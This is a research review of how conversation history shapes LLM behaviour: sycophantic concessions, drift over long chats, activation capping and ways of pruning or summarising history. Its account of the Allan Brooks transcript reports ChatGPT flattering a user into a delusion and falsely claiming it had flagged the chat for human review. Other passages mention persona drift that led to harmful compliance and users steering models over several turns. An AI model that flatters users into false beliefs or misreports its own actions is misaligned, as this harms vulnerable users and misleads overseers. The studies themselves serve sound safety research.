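When a user objects, the model's tendency to continue what it wrote earlier favours keeping its answer, while the objection makes it more likely to give way.

Nam and colleagues measured how often models switch sides to match their own earlier reply or the user's view, using 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking devices. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a yes or no 50 times per claim and noted which side each model usually took. Without further context, the models took the other side less than 5% of the time. They switched to the opposite view in 28% of responses when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view.

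This resembles a planted concession without any pressure, and it shows that text labelled as the model's own can change the model's stance even if no user has asked for that. The comparison with the user's influence is less certain, because the general set-up can repeat the assistant's reply over several turns, while the user states a view only once. The order also differed for programming problems, where a wrong suggestion from the user lowered scores by 45%, more than planted wrong replies did.

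Seeing its own earlier answer can strongly help a model resist pressure to change it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested models that had already answered, with the pressure coming from other AI agents rather than a user. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Seeing the answer also made two other models more resistant, but it made Llama give in more often. The comparison was exploratory, though the researchers changed nothing else in the conversation when they hid the answer.

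SycEval provides similar evidence. It presents some rebuttals after the model has answered and others before the question, in a single opening message. According to *PARROT*, the models agreed more often with the opening-message rebuttals, when the context contained no earlier answer from them. The order of the question and the rebuttal also differs, so the missing answer may not fully explain the result.

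In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models answer a question, receive advice and answer again, with the first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing the first answer raised the models' confidence in it and made them less likely to change it. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The same model can therefore keep its answer or abandon it, depending on which effect is stronger.

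*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2026) compares how models respond to conversations in which the user and the assistant have given conflicting information. Instruction-tuned models tended to side with the user, while reasoning models did so only weakly. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from the observation that models often defer to a user's follow-up objection, although they can judge more reliably when they see both answers side by side. A model that defers may therefore still be able to tell which answer is better.

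How far the objection must move the model depends on how firmly it held its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, express this in log-odds. With $\hat a$ for the model's own answer and $x$ for the answer the user suggests, the model's initial lead is:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \ln p_0(\hat a) - \ln p_0(x)$$

The model's answer can change to the user's suggestion, $x$, only if the user's objection shifts the log-odds toward $x$ by at least the original answer's lead over $x$. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and $x$ 10%, that lead is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. If seeing its own earlier answer adds another 1.0, the objection must shift the log-odds by at least 3.1.

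When a model concedes, its latest reply supports the user's claim, whereas before only its earlier answer and the user's conflicting objection were in the context. The concession stays there even if the user later withdraws the claim. This could explain why some models don't recover after a retraction, though nobody has tested it with planted concessions. It may also partly explain how some people lead a model over several turns to something it would refuse if asked directly.

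### Holding a right answer and accepting a better one

A model that never changed its answers would avoid every concession, but it would also reject the user's correct suggestions. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how well models reject wrong suggestions and accept correct ones. It applies this method, called "stick-or-switch", to 17 models, using medical exam questions and published clinical cases.

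In this test, the model first chooses between two possible answers. The user then suggests the remaining options one at a time, without arguing, and at each step the model can keep its choice or switch. In one version, the model starts with the correct answer and all later suggestions are wrong. In another, the researchers remove the correct answer, so the model should keep choosing "none of the above". A third version checks whether a model that has chosen "none of the above" will switch when the correct answer finally appears.

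Most models did worse than when they saw all the options at once, including 14 of the 17 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where accuracy fell by 16 points on average. The share of cases in which a model kept to a correct "none of the above" fell by 32 points. Larger models didn't reliably avoid the problem. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2 points when defending a correct diagnosis but 30 when defending "none of the above".

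Guo and colleagues call the loss a "conversation tax", but much of it could arise without path dependence. With four options, the model makes three decisions in a row. If it has a 10% chance of switching wrongly at each one, it keeps the correct answer through all three only 73% of the time, even if no decision affects the next. The conversation also ends at the first wrong switch, so the test can't show whether the model would have switched back or whether one wrong switch makes another more likely.

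In the third version, models that had chosen "none of the above" often switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, in some cases about half the time. Switching helps only if the model switches more readily to the right answer. A test that counted only abandoned answers would not distinguish the two kinds of switch, and one that counted only accepted corrections would make these models look flexible.

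FIGS, the benchmark that distinguishes pressure from new evidence, also distinguishes giving way from showing sympathy. Pulipaka and colleagues use the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. A model that agrees to comfort the user is sycophantic, while one that lectures them on physics and ignores the humiliation is accurate but unsupportive. A test that treats every kind word as giving way would give the lecture a good score.

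In FIGS, a simulated user sends the tested model five messages, adapting to its replies. Another model then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4 for sycophancy and separately for support, and lists which of ten rules the tested model broke. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target support. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the eight models they tested either yielded under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive.

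The failure rates don't show how common this is in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two scenarios for each combination of settings and, where only one made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fail, kept that one. Since the user keeps pressing in the harder scenarios, a high sycophancy score may reflect one lasting concession or several separate ones.

### When the tendency appears in training

Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text. They then train it on sample replies (supervised fine-tuning) and often on pairs of replies in which one is better (preference optimization). Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference optimization, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Two studies from October 2026 tested models from several stages of training.

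In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 saved model versions from 30 training histories. In one question, someone put peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a one-word verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as the assistant's answer. The user then disagrees, asks whether the model is sure, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening, and the model gives a second verdict.

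The neutral remark matters because models often drop a planted verdict without any pressure. An early version of OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time. Huang and Cai therefore count only the extra changes that an opposing opinion causes, averaged over the two planted verdicts $r$:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

Planting both verdicts for every question keeps a general preference for "wrong" or "acceptable" from being mistaken for sycophancy. It also means the measure counts a change from a bad verdict to a good one as giving way.

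In most of the training histories, models already gave way to the user before supervised fine-tuning began. For OLMo-3 7B, $S_{\text{op}}$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developers added data containing instructions. For Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Later training raised it in some models and lowered it in others.

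Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing 13 model versions from five training histories. They distinguish deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from dropping an answer already given when the user objects. Every base model deferred to claims, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training dropped its answers more often than its base model did.

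The two results may be compatible. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and the model's own answers, while Huang and Cai mostly used moral judgements and planted answers, which a model may abandon more easily. The studies also used different models. OLMo-3 was trained on instructions before the stage that Huang and Cai call post-training, so its base model had probably already learned something about how assistants respond.

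A model's confidence in an answer seems to do little to keep it from giving that answer up once the user names an alternative. Yao and colleagues found that, in this situation, most of the further-trained models gave up their most confident answers nearly as often as their least confident ones. They interpret this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence should need more of it to abandon a confident answer.

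Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base give way on different questions. For Tülu-3 70B, they tried to predict which questions would cause the largest changes in the finished model. The version from the preceding training stage identified them with 90% precision, while a sibling model trained from the same base did so with only 50%. An average rate of sycophancy therefore hides large differences between questions, and such differences can make unrelated concessions look like carryover.

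The researchers could extend their method to the decisive test fairly easily. After the user objects, they could plant a second verdict in which the model either gives way or holds firm, add the neutral remark, and ask for a third verdict.

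## Gradual drift over very long conversations

Drift can build up over dozens or hundreds of turns even if no reply differs much from the one before, so it usually cannot be traced to a single turn, as a concession can.

Researchers measure drift by comparing the model with a fixed reference. Some ask it the same question before and after a conversation. Others have a second model score how well each reply fits a role. Still others compare the model's word probabilities with those from its first turn or from another model, or track its activations. Asking a question repeatedly can affect the result, because the first answer stays in the conversation and may keep later answers similar to it. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this.

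### Opinions before and after a conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for an opinion, gave them a task and then asked again. In one task, the model debated a moral dilemma or a possibly harmful request with another model for ten rounds. In others, it read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the subject online, and the question concerned an issue such as gun control. The researchers also looked at actions that imply an opinion, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed:

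| Model | Opinions, debate | Actions, debate | Opinions, reading | Actions, reading | Opinions, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 |

Reading changed Grok 4's opinions the most, at 27.2%.

GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political opinions after doing research, so it doesn't answer those questions at random. Its answers on the dilemmas and requests may be less stable, since Geng and colleagues picked cases where models often disagree. Interpreting the 54.7% would require knowing how often GPT-5 changes its answer after an unrelated conversation of the same length.

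Some of the changes may also be justified, because the other model supplied arguments. Giving the model the same arguments in a single document would show how much the ten rounds of discussion add.

Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate. Random variation would produce some of that shift. A model that answers 30 or 70 at random, with equal probability, would move an average of 20 points by this measure, because half the time it would give the same answer and half the time it would move 40 points toward the other side.

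The effect of reading doesn't seem to depend on a few persuasive sentences. Across three conservative texts and ten political questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases. When the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, it still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases. They conclude that the overall framing causes the shift. However, the ten closest sentences alone produced a shift in 77% of cases and the fifty closest in 90%, so for these texts, either the closest sentences or the rest of the text could produce most or all of the effect.

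Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated opinions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss later drift in actions. Geng and colleagues didn't measure how long the changes last.

### Moving away from the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each character. The assistant axis is the direction from the mean of these averages to the model's activations when it behaves as it does by default. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to that default.

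The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware.

This drift may come mostly from the user's messages. The latest message alone predicted much of the next reply's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change from the previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, a change of subject should bring the model back. In one conversation, a series of ordinary how-to questions returned Qwen 3 32B to the normal range after it had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker. It then refused a request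 for help with a fake passport in half of the samples, although it had consistently complied with earlier requests.

A user's tenth message responds to the nine replies before it, so it partly reflects them. Sending the model the same tenth message with and without the earlier conversation would show how much the history itself affects the model's reply.

Position on the axis does affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this by preventing the model from moving too far from its default, which they call activation capping. With $h$ for the activations at a layer, $v$ for the axis and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed, they change $h$ as follows:

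$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The formula raises the position $\langle h,v\rangle$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues also replayed a few long conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user increasingly believed that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it was more cautious and didn't encourage the delusion. Such cases are good evidence that the shift in activations contributes to harmful replies, but the cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

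### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the common assumption that drift keeps growing. In one of its two tasks, a model must rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user pushes for an increasingly informal style over eight turns. In the other, models play customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline.

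At each turn, the researchers compared the tested model's probabilities for its next words, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, given the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence fluctuated within a limited range and didn't grow steadily. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The reminders also raised the score another model gave them for keeping to the goal, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

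A flat divergence doesn't necessarily mean that drift has levelled off. GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation, so if both models became equally informal, $D_t$ would stay flat while both drifted. It would also stay flat if neither model drifted but their writing styles had differed from each other since the first turn.

As further evidence, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

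$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back towards a stable level, $-a/b$. But $b$ is also negative when there is nothing to restore. Suppose each turn's divergence is an independent draw with mean $\mu$. After a value of $D_t$, the expected change is then $\mu - D_t$, which gives $a=\mu$ and $b=-1$. The "stable level" is just the average. The informative quantity is $1+b$, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn, which has the same role here as $\lambda_2$ in Simhi and colleagues' two-state chain. The table gives the results for the rewriting task:

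| Model | Reminders | $b$ | $1+b$ | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

For three of the six fits, $1+b$ is close to zero, as it would be for noise without memory. The last fit describes an unstable process, in which each deviation would be followed by a larger one in the opposite direction. This is probably a fitting artifact, since an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B also rose slightly with reminders.

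Conversations this short couldn't settle the question even with a perfect measure. Suppose every turn pushes a model one unit away from its starting point. If 98% of the existing drift carries over from one turn to the next, the total levels off at 50 units, but if all of it carries over, the total grows without limit. After ten turns, the model has drifted 9.1 units in the first case and 10 in the second, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. After 100 turns, it has drifted 43 units in the first case and 100 in the second.

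Separating the two possibilities would therefore take conversations of hundreds of turns, with the questions asked in separate copies of the conversation. The measure of drift also needs enough range, because a percentage of changed opinions has to level off eventually whatever the model does. The most useful comparison would start two conversations with very different replies, such as flattering ones in the first and measured ones in the second, and then give both the same user messages. If drift has a single stable level, the two should converge. If they level off at different points, drift is bounded but the early replies still have a permanent effect.

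### A formula for sudden change

A model could also switch abruptly from good to bad output. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, October 2026) reports on work at George Washington University that tries to predict when this happens. The formula is probably the one that *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives from a simplified model of attention. An earlier version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), covered a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention in a model.

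The formula represents good output, bad output and each item in the conversation so far as lists of numbers, $B$, $D$ and $P_i$. A dot product, such as $P_i\cdot B$, measures how well two of them align. The number of good outputs before the first bad one, rounded up, is:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours good output over bad, and the denominator measures how far each good output pulls the model towards bad output. $T$ is a constant that depends on the model's design. Johnson and Huo illustrate this with $B=(0.8,\,0)$, $D=(0.9,\,0.5)$ and a conversation of four items, two of which are $(0.4,\,-0.3)$. If the other two are $(0.2,\,0.2)$, which leans towards $D$, then with $T=1$ the model tips after one good output. If they are $(-0.2,\,-0.2)$, it tips after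 four.

This kind of late tipping requires $B\cdot D$ to be larger than $B\cdot B$, which means that each good output makes a bad one more likely, the opposite of carryover. If $B\cdot D$ is smaller, good output can become stable. The formula counts pieces of output, such as words or sentences, and has no separate term for turns.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on 18 combinations of prompts and models. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters and included GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has no chat training. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 combinations. Few of them involved delayed tipping, and always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13, three fewer than the formula.

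A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (July 2026), reports good agreement across several model families and argues that many AI failures are therefore foreseeable. For long conversations, the important test is whether the formula can predict the turn at which a current chat model will go wrong.

### The Allan Brooks transcript

Laboratory conversations of 10 or 15 turns are much shorter than some real ones. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 and came to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examines the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission.

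*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* analysis of the same transcript, gives the order of events. Brooks began by asking about pi. He then remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later called his vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary". Eight hours after the first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

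Later claims built on these. ChatGPT said that the new mathematics could be valuable in fields such as cryptography, and then that a simulation had used it to break standard encryption. It urged Brooks to warn security agencies, which would have been reasonable if the claim had been true. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT said this was because the findings were too serious. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

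ChatGPT wrote over a million words and Brooks about 90,000, so more than nine tenths of the transcript was the model's own output. The transcript was probably too long for the model to process all at once, so the first compliments may have influenced later replies only through text that repeated them. Similarly, Wan and colleagues' agent kept going back and forth after the planted moves were no longer in its input.

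ChatGPT's false claims also built on each other after Brooks had realised the truth. He said OpenAI needed to know, and ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it added that it had manually triggered a flag. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was marked for human review. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT has no way to trigger such a review.

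To test whether other models would have done the same, the *Times* journalists gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fewer than 20 messages from various points in the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new chat, Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. DT Next attributes the difference to the fresh start.

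That is plausible, but Brooks's summary to Gemini also differed from the messages in the test. It would be fairer to compare answers to the same question with and without the earlier messages. Still, fewer than 20 messages were enough in the test, which suggests that a delusional conversation can influence a model without thousands of turns of history. ChatGPT could still change its position, and it eventually said that the discovery wasn't real after Brooks confronted it with Gemini's verdict.

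We can't tell from a single transcript which early reply mattered, if any did, or what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered the first remark more coolly. Journalists and researchers studied this conversation because it went badly, and others may have begun with the same flattery and ended harmlessly. Other causes are possible. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT the month before, and a newer feature let the model draw on past chats. Brooks was also sleeping little and using cannabis, though he doubts the cannabis played a role. One could rerun the conversation many times from the "incredibly insightful" reply, but Brooks would have written different messages after a cooler answer.

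### How the user can close the loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, use a mathematical model to study the user's side. In the model, a user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. The claim is in fact true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The chance of it being "safe" or "dangerous" matches how strongly they currently believe each.
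2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs 12 more reports for that view than against it.

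Early rounds matter a great deal when the chatbot is always sycophantic ($\pi=1$). If the user happens to state the false view ("dangerous") first, the chatbot's report raises their belief in it to 60%, which makes them more likely to state it again. These rules imply that a user who starts this way ends up convinced of the false view about 74% of the time. The chance rises to 90% once the false view is two reports ahead, and to 97% at three.

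The chatbot in this model has no memory and reacts only to the user's latest opinion. All the path dependence comes from the user, whose beliefs are shaped by earlier replies. Replays with fixed user messages would therefore not capture this effect.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, $\pi$. With an impartial chatbot ($\pi=0$), users almost never became 99% sure of a falsehood. The share who did was higher at every level above zero, including 0.1, and reached one half at $\pi=1$. Chatbots that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than sycophantic ones did.

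Banning false statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select which true fact to report. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped more. These users estimated $\pi$ during the conversation, so they could recognize a very sycophantic chatbot. When $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that selected true facts misled them more than one that made things up, because its bias was harder to detect.

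The effect on informed users has to be small, however. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of $\pi$ they initially considered equally likely. For the first kind of user, the chance can be far above that limit, but only because they wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a very small rate would affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

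It is unclear how closely the model matches real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues suggest that $\pi$ is between 50% and 70%, based on SycEval, but most of the changed answers in that test went from wrong to right. Real users can also check a claim elsewhere, as Brooks eventually did.

### Company safeguards and periodic reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Adler told Nolan in an interview that OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks but hadn't connected it to its other safety systems. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour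 at Anthropic, told the *Times* that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd. Anthropic was training or instructing Claude to treat users' theories more critically.

These statements don't include a measure of how fast the safeguards weaken. Failure rates by turn number, for the same request made early and late in a conversation, would be more informative. According to Santa Clara University, OpenAI later published a post reporting progress, while Adler has cautioned that AI companies are more likely to publish analyses that make them look good.

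A small study presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested whether reminders to the model help. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues created nine simulated users designed to bring out the problem. Each had three 12-turn conversations. The model received periodic prompts to stay grounded in one conversation, a single safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Two other models scored each of the 27 conversations for endorsement of unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

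Periodic grounding lowered the score by an average of 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). A two-sided sign-flip test across the nine simulated users gives p = 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But periodic grounding did no better than the single instruction. The difference was 0.03 points, plus or minus about 0.2, so repeating the reminder may add little over 12 turns.

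The scoring models didn't have access to the reminders, but the style of the replies may have revealed them. A simple classifier identified the condition from the replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Each conversation also received only one score, so the result doesn't show whether the reminders slowed a gradual drift or made the model more cautious from the start.

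## Resetting, shortening or repairing the conversation history

A long chat that has gone wrong contains some text that does harm and some that the user still needs. The methods for cleaning it up differ mainly in how much of the transcript they discard. The table starts with the most drastic:

| Method | What the model reads | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | Only the new message | The user has to repeat everything that matters |
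| Last exchange only | The previous message and reply, then the new message | Earlier instructions disappear |
| User messages only | All user messages, with placeholders for the replies | Requests such as "fix the second one" make no sense |
| Rewritten request | One message that combines the user's earlier ones | The rewrite can lose or change details |
| Summarised replies | All user messages, with one sentence for each reply | The summary can keep an error or lose text the user wants to edit |
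| Single repair | Everything except the faulty step | Someone has to find the faulty step |
| Repetition | The whole transcript, with the user's facts restated | The errors stay in the context |

### Starting again or repeating the facts

Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to start a new one. They suggest first telling the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pasting the result into the new chat. Their CONCAT condition supports this advice. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of a task in one message (CONCAT) and 59.1 when it received one piece per turn.

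In CONCAT, however, the list of facts is always complete and correct. A model that writes the list after reading its own false assumptions may attribute them to the user, so the user should check the list before pasting it. The earlier replies in these tasks also contain nothing the user needs to keep. In a real project, a fresh chat loses the working draft and whatever the user and the model had agreed on.

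Laban and colleagues also tested two ways of repeating the user's facts without deleting anything. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual and one final message restates every fact. In SNOWBALL, each message restates all the earlier facts and adds a new one.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
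| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

For GPT-4o, the final recap recovered about half of the loss, and SNOWBALL recovered less than a fifth. But a final recap is hard to use in practice, because the software would have to identify the user's last message, and often even the user doesn't know which message that will be. Restating the facts at every turn avoids this problem but makes the transcript grow quickly. A task split into six pieces takes 21 pieces of user text instead of six.

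The recap results also indicate how much the old transcript hurts performance. The last message in RECAP contains the same facts as the single message in CONCAT, so the main difference is the conversation before it. If these conversations also ended at the first correct answer, GPT-4o saw the recap only in the 40.9% that had failed, and it then solved 43% of those. Given the same message in a new chat, it should have solved at least 78% of them, since it failed only 9.1% of all tasks in CONCAT. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's replies from that of the conversation's length, but it suggests that users should restate their facts in a new chat rather than at the end of the old one.

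### Real conversations with less history

Turns in real chats depend less on each other than turns in a sharded conversation, where the final answer depends on every turn. Huang and colleagues took 350 real chats, each 5 to 10 turns long, and had four models reply at every turn after the first, once with the full history and once with a reduced version. GPT-5 then judged which of the two replies was better and which stayed more on topic.

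When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, three of the four models did about as well on quality as with the full history, and all four stayed on topic about as well. Keeping only the last exchange worked equally well, and both contexts were about one-eighth as long as the full history. When only the user's messages were kept, one model matched its full-history results on quality and two did on staying on topic. When the whole history was deleted, no model matched its full-history results on either measure.

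The standard for "about as well" is lenient because a lower win rate qualifies if the two confidence intervals overlap or lie within ten percentage points of each other. Real but modest losses could therefore be counted as ties. Still, the judge often preferred the replies written from summaries.

So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and a model can often follow such feedback from the user's messages alone. Keeping only the last exchange may work so well because the latest reply usually contains the current version of the text or code.

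The replies in these histories came from the original chats, so other models had written them. When Huang and colleagues used each tested model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with the replies left out. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them kept in. Leaving out all replies can improve or worsen any single conversation, as it did in Li and colleagues' replays.

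One chat shows why a summary can work better than the full history. The user first asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, then for a different one that splits a single text. With the full history, the model reused much of its earlier code and wrote 21,000 characters without producing the requested function. With summaries, it wrote the function in about 5,000 characters. The summary kept the idea of the earlier code but not the code itself, which would have been a drawback if the user had wanted to change one line of it.

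Huang and colleagues call harmful carryover of this kind context pollution. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found context pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common form, the model kept to an earlier task or assumption despite a new instruction. The second most common was reused code, such as the UMAP setting that caused a bug in t-SNE code, and the third was repeated false facts. In one chat, GPT-5.2 couldn't open a link to an economics paper and answered from general knowledge. When the user later asked for a summary of the paper, it credited the paper to people who had written a different one. Given the same request without its earlier replies in the history, it named no authors.

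To test whether length caused the pollution, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia passages of the same length. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases. This was nearly inevitable, because the passages contained no bug or false fact for the model to carry over. The pollution would probably also have disappeared in some cases if the model had answered a second time with the original history, so rerunning it that way would be a useful control.

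Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. It estimates the probability $\hat P_i$ that the judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. Its inputs are the user's message, the conversation so far and their lengths. With $l_i$ for the length of the earlier replies at turn $i$ and $\bar l$ for the average length, each turn gets a score:

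$$S_i = \hat P_i - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar l}$$

The software keeps the replies if $S_i$ reaches a chosen threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a long context. For GPT-5.2, this kept over 99% of the performance of the full history with 87% of the tokens. The classifier is weak, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of only 0.61. Saving 13% of the tokens may not require an accurate classifier, so a comparison with omitting replies at random would be informative.

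### Automatic summaries

Coding assistants already shorten long sessions automatically. Huang and colleagues name Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as products with such methods, which include summarising the early turns once the context is nearly full. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, start much sooner and condense the conversation every few turns:

1. After turn 4, a second model condenses the four exchanges into one user message and one reply. Its prompt contains worked examples of what to keep word for word and what to leave out.
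2. Turn 5 still uses the full history, so the user doesn't have to wait for the condensing to finish.
3. From turn 6, the condensed pair replaces the first four exchanges.
4. After three more exchanges, the second model condenses them together with the earlier pair, and the cycle repeats.

A simple rule skips the condensing when it looks risky, that is, when the user has written more than 1,000 tokens over the four turns and the model's replies share much of their wording.

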